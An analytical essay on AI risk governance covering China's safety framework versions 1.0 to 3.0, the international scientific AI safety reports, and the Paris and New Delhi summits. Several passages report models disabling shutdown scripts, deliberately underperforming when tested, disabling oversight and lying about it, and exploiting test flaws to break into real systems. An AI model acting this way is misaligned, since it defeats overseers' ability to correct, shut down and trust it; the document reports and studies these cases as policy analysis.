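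The Framework is not law. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares it to the voluntary AI risk guidance published by America's standards agency, but predicts that China will turn its version into binding standards much faster. Specialists from government institutes, universities and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the second version. The Framework therefore commits Beijing to less than the Bletchley Declaration, which China accepted as a state.

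### One sentence in two languages

In the official English of version 1.0, "there is a risk of" AI acquiring outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware, seeking power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The Chinese sentence is more cautious than the English, which reads as a finding. China Media Project (2024), a research group that studies Chinese political language, translated it as "it is not ruled out that AI can" do these things, which means only that nobody has shown the danger to be impossible. Britain's Government Office for Science had used almost the same wording as the Chinese for its finding on existential threats in October 2023.

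The word translated as "safety" in the framework's title, *anquan*, also means security, so the committee could list very different risks together. AI seizing control appears alongside biased algorithms, leaked business secrets, threats to "ideological security" and foreign governments cutting off the supply of chips.

TC260 released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in the China Daily article *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, translates its warning as "it cannot be excluded" that AI may go through sudden, unexpected "leaps" in intelligence. AI would then go through the same four steps (acquiring resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power) and compete with humanity for control. The leap is new and makes the loss of control sudden, but the drafters still didn't explain why a more intelligent system would want power.

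Between versions 1.0 and 2.0, the remedies for loss of control changed more than the warning. The table of risks and technical countermeasures at the end of version 1.0 lists only one for loss of control, emergency measures for AI used in government, critical infrastructure, and public health and safety. This would not cover an experimental model in a company's laboratory. Version 2.0 adds a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix that calls for a control system through which people "retain the final decision-making authority". It also proposes "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Such a switch would not stop a copy running elsewhere, and copying is a step in the framework's own loss-of-control scenario.

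### Weapons and a familiar clause

Version 1.0 also warns that AI could greatly reduce the skills that non-experts need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and that it could design cyber weapons by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Joe Biden's executive order had given the same two examples in the same sequence ten months earlier, using the same four verbs in the first. The committee named no source, but so close a match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The drafters replaced the order's radiological weapons with missiles and omitted its third example, AI that evades oversight through deception, from this passage.

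If the Chinese drafters borrowed the clause, its appearance in the framework is not independent confirmation of the danger, and they added no evidence of their own.

Version 2.0 gives a fuller account, under the heading of losing control over knowledge of these weapons. Developers train models on broad collections of data that may include basic weapons science. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, looking up documents while composing an answer. Extremists or terrorists, who are more specific actors than the "non-experts" of 2024, could use either route to learn how to make a weapon. Sheehan and Singer call this passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern models inevitably absorb knowledge with military uses during training.

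One of the proposed remedies, keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, was already in version 1.0. It addresses only the first route, because a system that searches for documents can still find material its developer left out of training. Version 1.0 also recommended tracing how customers use AI systems, which could help with both routes.

### More explicit than Bletchley

At Bletchley, 28 countries mentioned only "issues of control". China's AI Safety Governance Framework described what an AI system would do to escape control. Engineers can test for two of the steps, acquiring resources and self-copying. The scenario also includes self-awareness, which does not appear in the Bletchley or Seoul texts and has no agreed test. The scenario doesn't need it, because a program could copy itself and acquire computing power without being aware of anything.

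Neither version of the framework sets a number of deaths or an amount of damage. Version 1.0 recommends registering AI systems whose computing and reasoning capacities reach "a certain threshold", but does not specify the threshold. According to *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, Version 2.0 has five risk levels, from low to extremely serious, based on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. The drafters did not rule out loss of control, but they gave no probability, no date more specific than "in the future" and no supporting study.

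### Xi's initiative and the scientists

The Framework's only source on record is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. TC260 wrote that it had drawn up the Framework to implement the initiative. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a state think tank's report on governing AI risks, summarises the initiative's advice on risk as making AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. This explains why TC260 wrote about control, but not why it listed the steps by which control could be lost, because a regulator could pursue controllability without considering that AI might copy itself.

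Chinese scientists who worked with Western colleagues already knew the steps. Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about the risk of extinction, and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University both signed the extinction statement. Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, helped convene the International Dialogues on AI Safety with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The group's red lines of March 2024 covered AI copying itself without approval, seeking power, and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Framework included all three six months later.

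The framework's wording resembles the scientists' red lines, but TC260 did not credit the scientists. Its drafters could have found the ideas of acquiring resources and self-copying in ARC Evals' 2023 definition. The idea of self-awareness must have come from another source, because the red lines did not include it.

The scientists' access to officials is better documented for version 2.0. *Special Edition*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, covers the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned there that AI that repeatedly improves itself could escape control. Geoffrey Hinton met Chinese officials privately, and Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines. Two months later, TC260 published version 2.0, which mentions sudden leaps in intelligence.

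Observers disagree about how much such access achieves. An analyst in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* (May 2026) thought that groups inside China had raised these dangers and gained some traction with the leadership. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* says academic debate seems to have "limited influence on actual policymaking". Both may be right, since a government can easily include ideas in a voluntary framework before it has decided to act on them.

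### Evidence arrives in 2026

In September 2026, the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* warned that AI had begun to show signs of recursive self-improvement, and that it might develop at a speed and in a direction that humans cannot foresee or control. The framework also called for research into shared rules on catastrophic risks.

A box in the Chinese text describes what models had reportedly done. Some refused to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse. To raise their scores, some exploited flaws in a test environment and broke out into real systems. The drafters attributed this to industry reports and named no model or company. The last case fits the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's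 *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

These reports are much better evidence than a statement that something can't be ruled out. They support only part of the scenario, because a model that disables a script to finish its work is resisting control without seeking power over people. They also weaken the case for the 2025 one-click control, which fails if the system can disable the switch.

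### Standards, emergencies, law and testing

TC260 moved quickly on ordinary standards. In January 2025, four months after version 1.0, it published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement the Framework. Rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within the year. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading risks.

This work included little on loss of control. The first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. On 22 September 2025, a week after version 2.0, TC260 issued guidelines for responding to AI emergencies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that they classify and grade incidents but do not explicitly address frontier risks. According to the newsletter, a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law creates no binding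 duties for developers. China has no general AI law, although experts were still circulating drafts in October 2026.

More recent documents come closer to the loss-of-control scenario. TC260's 2026 ethics guideline includes the principle "Control Remains with Humans", as translated in SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). The committee also published a 90-page report on AI agents. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the report as mostly about near-term problems such as data leaks, though the report also recommends limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

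Testing is the weakest part of the framework. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional tests for poisoned training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His remark appears in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report on version 3.0. Concordia AI runs its own tests of frontier models. The headline of its May 2026 results, listed in its *AI Safety in China*, was that safeguards against misuse were improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

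### How seriously Beijing takes it

Sceptics can point to China's binding AI rules. Sheehan and Singer write that the main driver of these rules has been control over politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary drivers. They also find that Beijing gives development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". The Framework's principles support this finding. Version 1.0 includes the instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and version 3.0 describes innovation as the first priority.

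A state-affiliated think tank went further than TC260 in assessing how likely loss of control is. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the think tank accepted the risk of losing control of artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term. That judgment is defensible, and it explains why regulators would acknowledge the danger in writing and then work on other problems.

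American critics doubt China's sincerity in international AI talks. A specialist told Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing had used AI safety talks under Biden mainly to gather information about the United States, and had often sent diplomats without technical knowledge. This is a reason to distrust Chinese negotiators, but it matters less for the Framework, which Sheehan and Singer think is meant mostly for readers in China. TC260 released version 2.0 during China's annual cybersecurity week. A government interested only in its image would probably have waited a week for the UN General Assembly, where world leaders were due to gather.

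The two motives also overlap. Sheehan and Singer suggest that the party fears AI escaping human control partly because such AI would also be outside the party's control. A government that wants to control what chatbots write also has reason to want a reliable way to shut them down.

Unlike China's censorship rules, the framework's provisions on self-copying and resistance to shutdown are not binding. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng calls version 3.0 a benchmark that regulators may follow when supervising companies. The standard for grading risks could give the provisions more force if TC260 assigns a model a lower risk grade only after the company proves it can shut the model down.

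## The scientific reports that governments commissioned

In 2024, China's drafters described how people might lose control of AI, but they offered evidence for it only in 2026. The governments at Bletchley Park also made their claims first, then commissioned a scientific report to find out how far the evidence supported them. An interim version came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. In a parallel effort at the United Nations, an advisory body reported in September 2024 and a scientific panel published preliminary findings in July 2026.

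### Who chose the authors and who could object

Britain chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the Bletchley report, and its AI Safety Institute hosted the secretariat. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN nominated an advisory panel to comment on drafts, but the writers had full discretion over the text. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) lists the nominees, including Hiroaki Kitano of the Sony Group, Saif Khan of the US Commerce Department, and Yi Zeng, who had warned the Security Council about extinction.

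Rishi Sunak modelled the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which gives governments more say because they approve each summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, but governments find it hard to disown a sentence they have approved. No government approved the text of the Bletchley report, so none is committed to its findings.

Bengio and the secretariat let panel members who still disagreed with the interim report add a note at the back. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, did so. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared readers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever governments did. He also called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. In the main text, the writers reported disagreements as what "some experts" and "other experts" believed, usually without saying how many held each view.

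The OECD also had a nominee by the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025). The next edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, has no section for dissenting notes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) considered reviewers' comments and incorporated them "where appropriate". In their announcement of that edition, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) counted 29 nominating nations, one fewer than in 2024. The missing country is the United States, whose representative had dismissed "so-called existential risk" in the Security Council five months earlier.

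Secretary-General Guterres picked the 39 members of the UN advisory body. Carme Artigas, a former Spanish official, and James Manyika of Google chaired it. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, grouped risks by who or what is vulnerable, such as children or elections, and did not weigh the evidence for each scenario. It included a poll of several hundred experts, about seven in ten of whom feared that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The poll measured how worried the experts were, not whether they were right. The body's main contribution was to recommend a standing scientific panel.

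The General Assembly appointed the forty members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in February 2026. They first met in March, and the panel published its *Preliminary Report* (2026) on 1 July. Members affirmed a "broad consensus" but did not have to endorse every point, and the panel printed no individual dissents.

### Biological weapons

In May 2024, the interim report found "no strong evidence" that existing AI systems helped people make biological weapons. It relied on a few studies with mixed results, none of which tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work. It did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, because too little research existed. American officials had already grouped all four kinds of weapon in a single legal clause.

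The International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, described greater risks than the interim version had. According to the report, new models could write better instructions for making pathogens and toxins than those written by people with doctorates, though nobody knew how useful the instructions would be to novices. OpenAI had raised its rating of this danger from low to medium.

A year later, Bengio and colleagues found that AI matched or exceeded experts on many relevant tests of knowledge, and that several companies had added safeguards because they could not rule out that AI would meaningfully help novices. They contrasted Anthropic's trial, which they counted as showing substantial help, with the earlier null results. They still saw "substantial uncertainty" about the overall risk, since an attacker also needs equipment and materials.

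Between 2024 and 2026, the question changed from whether anyone had shown a danger to whether anyone could show that there was none. The interim report addressed the first question, and the companies based their decisions in 2025 on the second. A model with little knowledge would pass both tests, but one with extensive knowledge could pass the first and fail the second, even if it never helped anyone build anything. The companies' caution is therefore good evidence that they could no longer show their models were safe, but much weaker evidence that the danger had increased.

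The 2026 edition also covered specialised biological design tools, which governments have discussed less than chatbots. One survey of 375 biological AI tools found that only 3 percent had any safeguards. Another found high potential for misuse in 23 percent of the best-performing tools, and most of those were fully open source. Researchers had used one model to design a complete virus that infects bacteria, not people.

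The report covers only evidence published before December 2025, so it omits Hong and colleagues' largely null laboratory trial, which came out in the same month as the report. The UN panel published later and could have considered the trial. It wrote that "studies show" AI progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and deploy engineered biological agents, but that passage cites no study. The claim fits the written tests much better than the laboratory results. However, the panel listed the subject among its evidence gaps and called the actual extent of the risk poorly understood.

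### Loss of control

The interim report recorded broad agreement among experts that existing AI could not cause a loss of control. They disagreed about future systems. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it unlikely but severe enough to deserve attention.

Part of the case for concern was mathematical. Models of idealised agents suggested that many agents capable of planning well enough would gather resources and resist being switched off. But most of these proofs assume that the agent's goal is chosen at random, whereas developers can considerably influence what their systems learn to pursue. The rest relied heavily on expert opinion. The report cited the extinction statement, but pointed out that it doesn't mention loss of control and that scientists' opinions can't replace research. The report also said that an irreversible loss of control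 need not be a catastrophe. Computer viruses, for example, have spread beyond anyone's ability to recall them without bringing down the internet.

The January 2025 edition reached the same conclusion about existing systems and noted modest advances in the relevant abilities. By February 2026, researchers had run many more experiments. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on tests when told that high scores would bring restrictions. However, agents still failed at long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power, an important step in copying themselves.

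Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI showed early signs of the abilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible. They set three conditions for loss of control: a system must have the capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. British officials had listed almost the same conditions in October 2023. The new experiments mostly concern capability. They provide less evidence about tendency, because in several of them the researchers gave the model a motive, such as an instruction to succeed at all costs, and the results reveal little about how it behaves without one.

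The UN panel wrote in a more urgent tone that the risk of losing control of AI agents "grows significantly" as people give them more autonomy, and that existing oversight can't manage this risk adequately. It pointed to models that can tell when they are being tested, and to AI's growing role in writing the code for new AI. Its section on agents doesn't repeat the finding that existing systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control, or mention the experts who find the scenario implausible. Five months of progress might have justified dropping the finding, but the panel should have explained why it did so.

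The panel's citation is particularly weak for its statement that reliable methods of keeping control remain underdeveloped. It cites a theoretical paper from 2015 on designing AI that accepts correction, which can show that the problem was open then but not that it is still unsolved. More recent work, including the 2026 safety report, does support the panel's conclusion.

| Report | Biological weapons | Loss of control | AI in nuclear decisions |
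|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | No strong evidence of a current danger | Existing AI can't cause it; experts divided on the future | Not assessed |
| First full report, January 2025 | Better instructions; value to novices uncertain | Same verdict; modest advances in relevant abilities | Not assessed |
| Second full report, February 2026 | Developers can't rule out help to novices; overall effect uncertain | Early signs, but not enough to cause it | Not assessed |
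| UN panel, July 2026 | Less expertise needed; extent of risk poorly understood | Risk grows with autonomy; oversight inadequate | Excluded by its mandate |

None of the four reports gives a probability for either scenario. The climate panel defines its terms by probability ranges, so "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent. The AI reports use phrases such as "broad consensus" and "substantial uncertainty", which have no fixed meaning, so readers can't measure how much a conclusion has changed between editions.

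### Why no report covers nuclear escalation

These scientists gave no verdict on the nuclear scenario because they were not asked for one. The interim report left military uses of AI to "other fora". None of the eight risk chapters in the 2026 edition is about military use. Resolution 79/325 limits the UN panel to "the non-military domain". The panel's members concluded that this also excludes military uses of chemical and biological technology, so their remarks on biological weapons concern only non-state actors.

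Governments therefore commissioned scientific assessments of the two scenarios in which companies build the dangerous system, but not of the one in which governments build it themselves. There are practical reasons for this, since states keep the software in their nuclear systems secret and a public panel would have little to examine. But scientists could review records of past false alarms, research on how far people trust automated warnings, and simulations in which language models escalated crises. The General Assembly has called for human control of nuclear systems but has not asked any scientific body to review this evidence.

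### The evidence dilemma

The January 2025 report introduced the term "evidence dilemma", and the later reports made it central. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its risks takes time to collect. In Bengio and colleagues' version, a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. This describes the problem accurately, but to decide which mistake to risk, a government also needs to estimate consequences, probabilities and timing.

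Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. Paying for it this year is worthwhile if the chance of the disaster this year is above 0.2 percent. Because that threshold is so low, a lack of conclusive evidence is a poor reason to do nothing. The case for paying is stronger if the safeguard takes a long time to build, or if the evidence would arrive only after the harm. It is weaker if a year's research could settle the question and the safeguard could be in place soon afterwards.

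Several measures pass this test, including screening synthetic DNA orders and requiring companies to report incidents. Incident reporting costs little and produces the missing evidence. Timing matters for model weights because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government that waits for proof of danger has in effect chosen to allow release. But restricting weights can also hinder medical research, since most biological AI tools are open and researchers use them to develop medicines. The argument for early action is therefore less one-sided for model weights than for DNA screening.

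The dilemma can be used to justify any claim when the stakes have no upper limit. If somebody says that the disaster would cost a thousand times more, the safeguard is worth buying at a probability of one in 500,000. Nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that has never happened, so the decision depends on the size of the imagined disaster. The same reasoning can be used to argue against safeguards. Someone convinced that AI will soon cure most cancers can say that proof will come too late for patients who die while regulators hesitate.

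Evaluators have good reason to suspect that some models recognise tests and hide what they can do. But if evaluators treat every low score as concealment, no result could reassure them, so they need separate evidence that a model is hiding its abilities. Sometimes they have it. During one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 wrote in its reasoning that the task might be a test and considered failing it on purpose. A low score deserves suspicion when it comes with reasoning like this, but is otherwise some reassurance.

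Governments also have some control over how long the dilemma lasts. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies have announced for data centres. For the biological scenario, at least, evidence is missing largely because few people have paid for it. Money would help less with loss of control, since researchers can't stage the event, but they could still say in advance which results would raise or lower their concern. Bengio and colleagues admit that it is still hard to say at what level of ability governments should make safeguards compulsory.

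Public statements have tended to leave out the danger of acting too early. The UN panel's summary says that by the time evidence exists, "it might be too late". A United Nations (2026) press release quoted Bengio, a co-chair of the panel, as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Science can't guarantee this for most powerful technologies either, so the lack of a guarantee doesn't show how large the danger is. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reported that Guterres told governments at the launch, "do not wait."

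### Shared authors and company data

Bengio chaired the Bletchley reports and co-chairs the UN panel. He also signed the pause letter and the extinction statement, helped lead the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice and briefed the Security Council. At least four other panel members had contributed to the Bletchley series, among them Balaraman Ravindran, who was India's nominee, and Bernhard Schölkopf, a senior adviser in 2026. Amandeep Gill, the UN's nominee in 2024, coordinates the panel's secretariat. The panel also relies on the series for evidence, citing the 2026 report on the evidence dilemma and the state of AI governance. Because of this overlap, agreement between the two bodies about loss of control should carry somewhat more weight than one body's opinion but clearly less than two independent opinions.

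There are good replies to this objection. Thirty-five of the panel's forty members have no obvious link to the Bletchley series, and they came from every region of the world. The panel gave far more space than the Bletchley writers did to neglected languages, children's rights and the concentration of computing power, so Bengio evidently did not set its priorities alone. The Bletchley series also had well-known sceptics as senior advisers, including Arvind Narayanan. A more specific concern is that the 2026 report lists AI without goals of its own, which could oversee other systems, among promising research directions. LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded, works on this. The idea may be sound, but his affiliation, which the report prints beside his name, is relevant to judging it.

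The criticism that the reports rely on company data is harder to answer. In 2024 Bengio excluded input from companies to avoid conflicts of interest, but he then invited them to submit evidence because they were driving most of the progress. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition. That edition's chart of AI performance on weapons-related tests uses figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the one trial it cites as showing that AI substantially helps novices is Anthropic's own. The UN panel recognised the problem, writing that assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

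Company data can understate or exaggerate a danger, since a developer may gain from either. The evidence on loss of control is somewhat better protected from this bias, because outside groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute produced much of it. However, these groups usually depend on companies for access to the models.

People who disagree about extreme risks can each find fault with the reports. Seoighe's complaint about their negative tone became harder to answer in 2026, when the report covered only "emerging risks" and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Bengio argued that uncertainty is greatest at the frontier and that the UN panel would cover the wider effects. This division is sensible, but a minister who reads only the Bletchley series will get a distorted view of how AI affects people today.

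Someone who considers extinction plausible could make the opposite complaint, that the UN panel gives loss of control too little space. It is one of nine lettered points in the section on AI agents, which is one of eight sections in the panel's main chapter on evidence. The panel's other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the launch that the risks "to our species" were too high. The *Preliminary Report* warns of catastrophic outcomes but does not mention a threat to the species, so her remark is not one of its findings.

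### What governments did with the findings

Governments had their first opportunity to use the interim report within days, at the Seoul summit. Ministers welcomed it but did not cite it for their warning about chemical and biological weapons. It could hardly have supported that warning, because it had found no strong evidence for the biological claim and had declined to assess the chemical one. The ministers' wording was conditional and did not contradict the report, but it came from elsewhere, probably the executive order and the companies' own safety frameworks.

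Bengio and colleagues took the scope of the 2026 report from a political text, the Bletchley Declaration. To explain their focus on emerging risks, they quoted its statement that particular dangers arise at the frontier of AI. The declaration, which had led governments to commission the reports, cited no evidence for that statement.

The UN gave its panel a more regular forum for presenting its findings. The panel was due to present them at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, less than a week after publication. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

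## The Paris and New Delhi summits, where the scenarios receded

The first full edition of the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park came out in January 2025, in time for the next summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February. The governments that signed the summit's statement (a different text from the Paris Declaration of November 2026) did not mention the report, biological weapons, loss of control or catastrophe of any kind. Ministers in Seoul had described two catastrophe scenarios in some detail in May 2024, nine months earlier. In New Delhi, a year after the Paris summit, a larger group of countries endorsed a declaration with even less about danger.

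### The wording, phrase by phrase

The number of times the word "risk" appears, in any form, gives a rough measure of the change. It appears 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, once in the Paris statement (full text in Prime Minister of Canada, 2025) and never in the New Delhi declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The Paris mention concerns "information integrity", which is roughly the problem of disinformation. The Bletchley governments had also mentioned disinformation, but only after cybersecurity and biotechnology.

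The Bletchley Declaration referred to biological risk with one word, "biotechnology". In Seoul, ministers warned about models that help "non-state actors" with chemical or biological weapons, and cited the two treaties that ban those weapons and Security Council resolution 1540. The Paris statement did not mention the subject.

The Bletchley text referred to loss of control as "issues of control", and the Seoul text described models that "evade human oversight". In Paris and New Delhi, adjectives replaced these descriptions. The Paris signatories said AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". Those in New Delhi said it should be "secure, trustworthy and robust", and their text didn't use the words "safe" or "safety". A model that secretly copies itself to a rented server is not trustworthy, but an engineer wouldn't know from that word to test for copying.

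One passage in the Indian text reads like a milder version of a Bletchley sentence. In 2023 governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The drafters may have worked from the older text or just used the same diplomatic vocabulary.

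The Seoul ministers had also hoped to bring proposals to Paris on the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The Paris signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there", but their statement included no thresholds. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul.

| Text | Biological weapons | Loss of control | Size of harm | Other main subjects |
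|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Biotechnology" as an area of concern | "Issues of control" | "Serious, even catastrophic" | Cybersecurity, shared research |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Help to "non-state actors" | Evading "human oversight" | "Severe" | Innovation, inclusivity |
| Paris, February 2025 | None | None | None | Access, jobs, energy |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | None | None | None | Access, skills, growth |

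In place of catastrophe scenarios, the Paris signatories listed six priorities, including wider access to AI, its effect on work, and sustainability. They planned a network of observatories to study AI and jobs, and welcomed an observatory on energy with the International Energy Agency. The New Delhi declaration has seven pillars, which India called chakras, including skills, scientific research and energy efficiency. Both summits also gave more prominence to national sovereignty. In Paris, countries were to have "ownership of their transition strategies", and in New Delhi they promised to cooperate "while respecting national sovereignty".

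Most of these subjects had come up before. The Bletchley governments had supported help for developing countries, and the Seoul ministers had encouraged low-power chips, although the Paris signatories said they were discussing energy at a summit for the first time. But the texts were now almost entirely about development.

### What France and India wanted

The French government replaced "safety" with "action" in the summit's name. According to *France’s AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Emmanuel Macron wanted to convey optimism and opportunity, and the summit's themes were investment, culture, the environment and inclusion. Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and Ursula von der Leyen followed with a €200 billion European fund.

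The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh describes the effect on the programme in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or companies' safety frameworks hastily arranged meetings in hotels around the city. Participants discussed the scientific report in a back room, and a speaker in the opening session dismissed existential risk as science fiction. Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that present harms received little discussion either, which suggests that the organisers were avoiding bad news in general.

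India had a different reason for moving away from catastrophe scenarios. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes how the hosts shifted the emphasis from frontier risks to AI's effects on development, under the slogan "People, Planet and Progress". *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) presents the event as part of India's ambition to be a counterweight to the United States and China. Most of the countries India wanted to lead do not build frontier models, and in the Security Council they had spent more time discussing access to AI than catastrophe.

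### Vance's speech and two refusals

The US vice president, JD Vance, addressed the Paris summit on 11 February. According to the transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said his subject was AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he treated as the theme of an earlier summit. He made four points, none of which concerned a catastrophe scenario: American AI would remain the world's standard, excessive regulation could kill the industry, AI must be free of ideological bias, and it should create jobs. He also argued that restricting development would "unfairly benefit incumbents", meaning established companies, an objection Senator Ted Cruz had raised against Joe Biden's executive order.

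The speech came too late to explain why the scenarios were missing. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that by the evening of 6 February every EU member state had voted to endorse the statement. American officials may have applied pressure earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the United States had insisted that the statement not mention existential risk, the environmental impact of AI or the United Nations. The final text covers the environment and refers to the UN repeatedly, so if the organisers received these demands, they ignored two of the three. The phrase "existential risk" is absent, but it was not in the Bletchley or Seoul texts either.

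The United States did not sign and, Law Gazette reported, declined to give its reasons. Many observers guessed that it disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. According to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025), Downing Street said Britain had not signed because the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, gave the same account in July and pointed out that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

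Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, said in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* that it was difficult to see what the British government disagreed with in the Paris statement. Britain may have objected to what the text left out. British officials had worked to get biotechnology and control into the Bletchley Declaration, and the Paris statement included neither. But in February 2026 Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which has even less on security, although the reasons it gave for refusing the Paris statement applied to that text too.

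Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, as did the EU and the African Union Commission. Six of the 28 countries at Bletchley did not sign: Britain, Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United States. Ninety countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund joined the New Delhi text. The countries included the United States, Britain and China, as well as Russia, which had joined none of the earlier summit texts.

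The New Delhi declaration won wide agreement partly because its signatories promised little. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and on security it recommends "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that "enable innovation". This was close to what Vance had asked for in Paris, and it gave an American government that disliked international rules little to object to.

### A new name for the British institute

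On 14 February 2025, three days after Britain refused to sign, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the institute would concentrate on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office and test models from any country, open or closed. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, which he left to other programmes in his department.

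Loss of control stayed in the remit, though Kyle didn't use the phrase in the letter. Citing the scientific report, he wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. Ó hÉigeartaigh quotes him saying more bluntly that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and that governments must avoid it "at all costs". The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced the institute's first grant fund after the change, which offered up to £200,000 a project for subjects including human oversight and control of highly capable systems.

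Kyle told the Commons, in a written statement printed in *Monday 24th February 2025*, that the new name reflected priorities the staff had "always focused on". That isn't quite right, because Rishi Sunak's government had launched the institute to study risks ranging from bias to a complete loss of human control, and Kyle dropped bias while keeping the catastrophic risks. Birtwistle was among those who criticised that choice in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group, objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory, which it saw as a turn towards military and security uses of frontier models that have serious vulnerabilities.

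### Rival stories about AI risk

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) sorts the public argument about AI risk into three camps and analyses a manifesto from each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, expects a misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity and wants an international "off switch" for AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen holds that growth solves material problems and that regulation hinders growth. The Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by Timnit Gebru, wants technology to be accountable to the communities it affects and defends the right not to build a harmful system at all.

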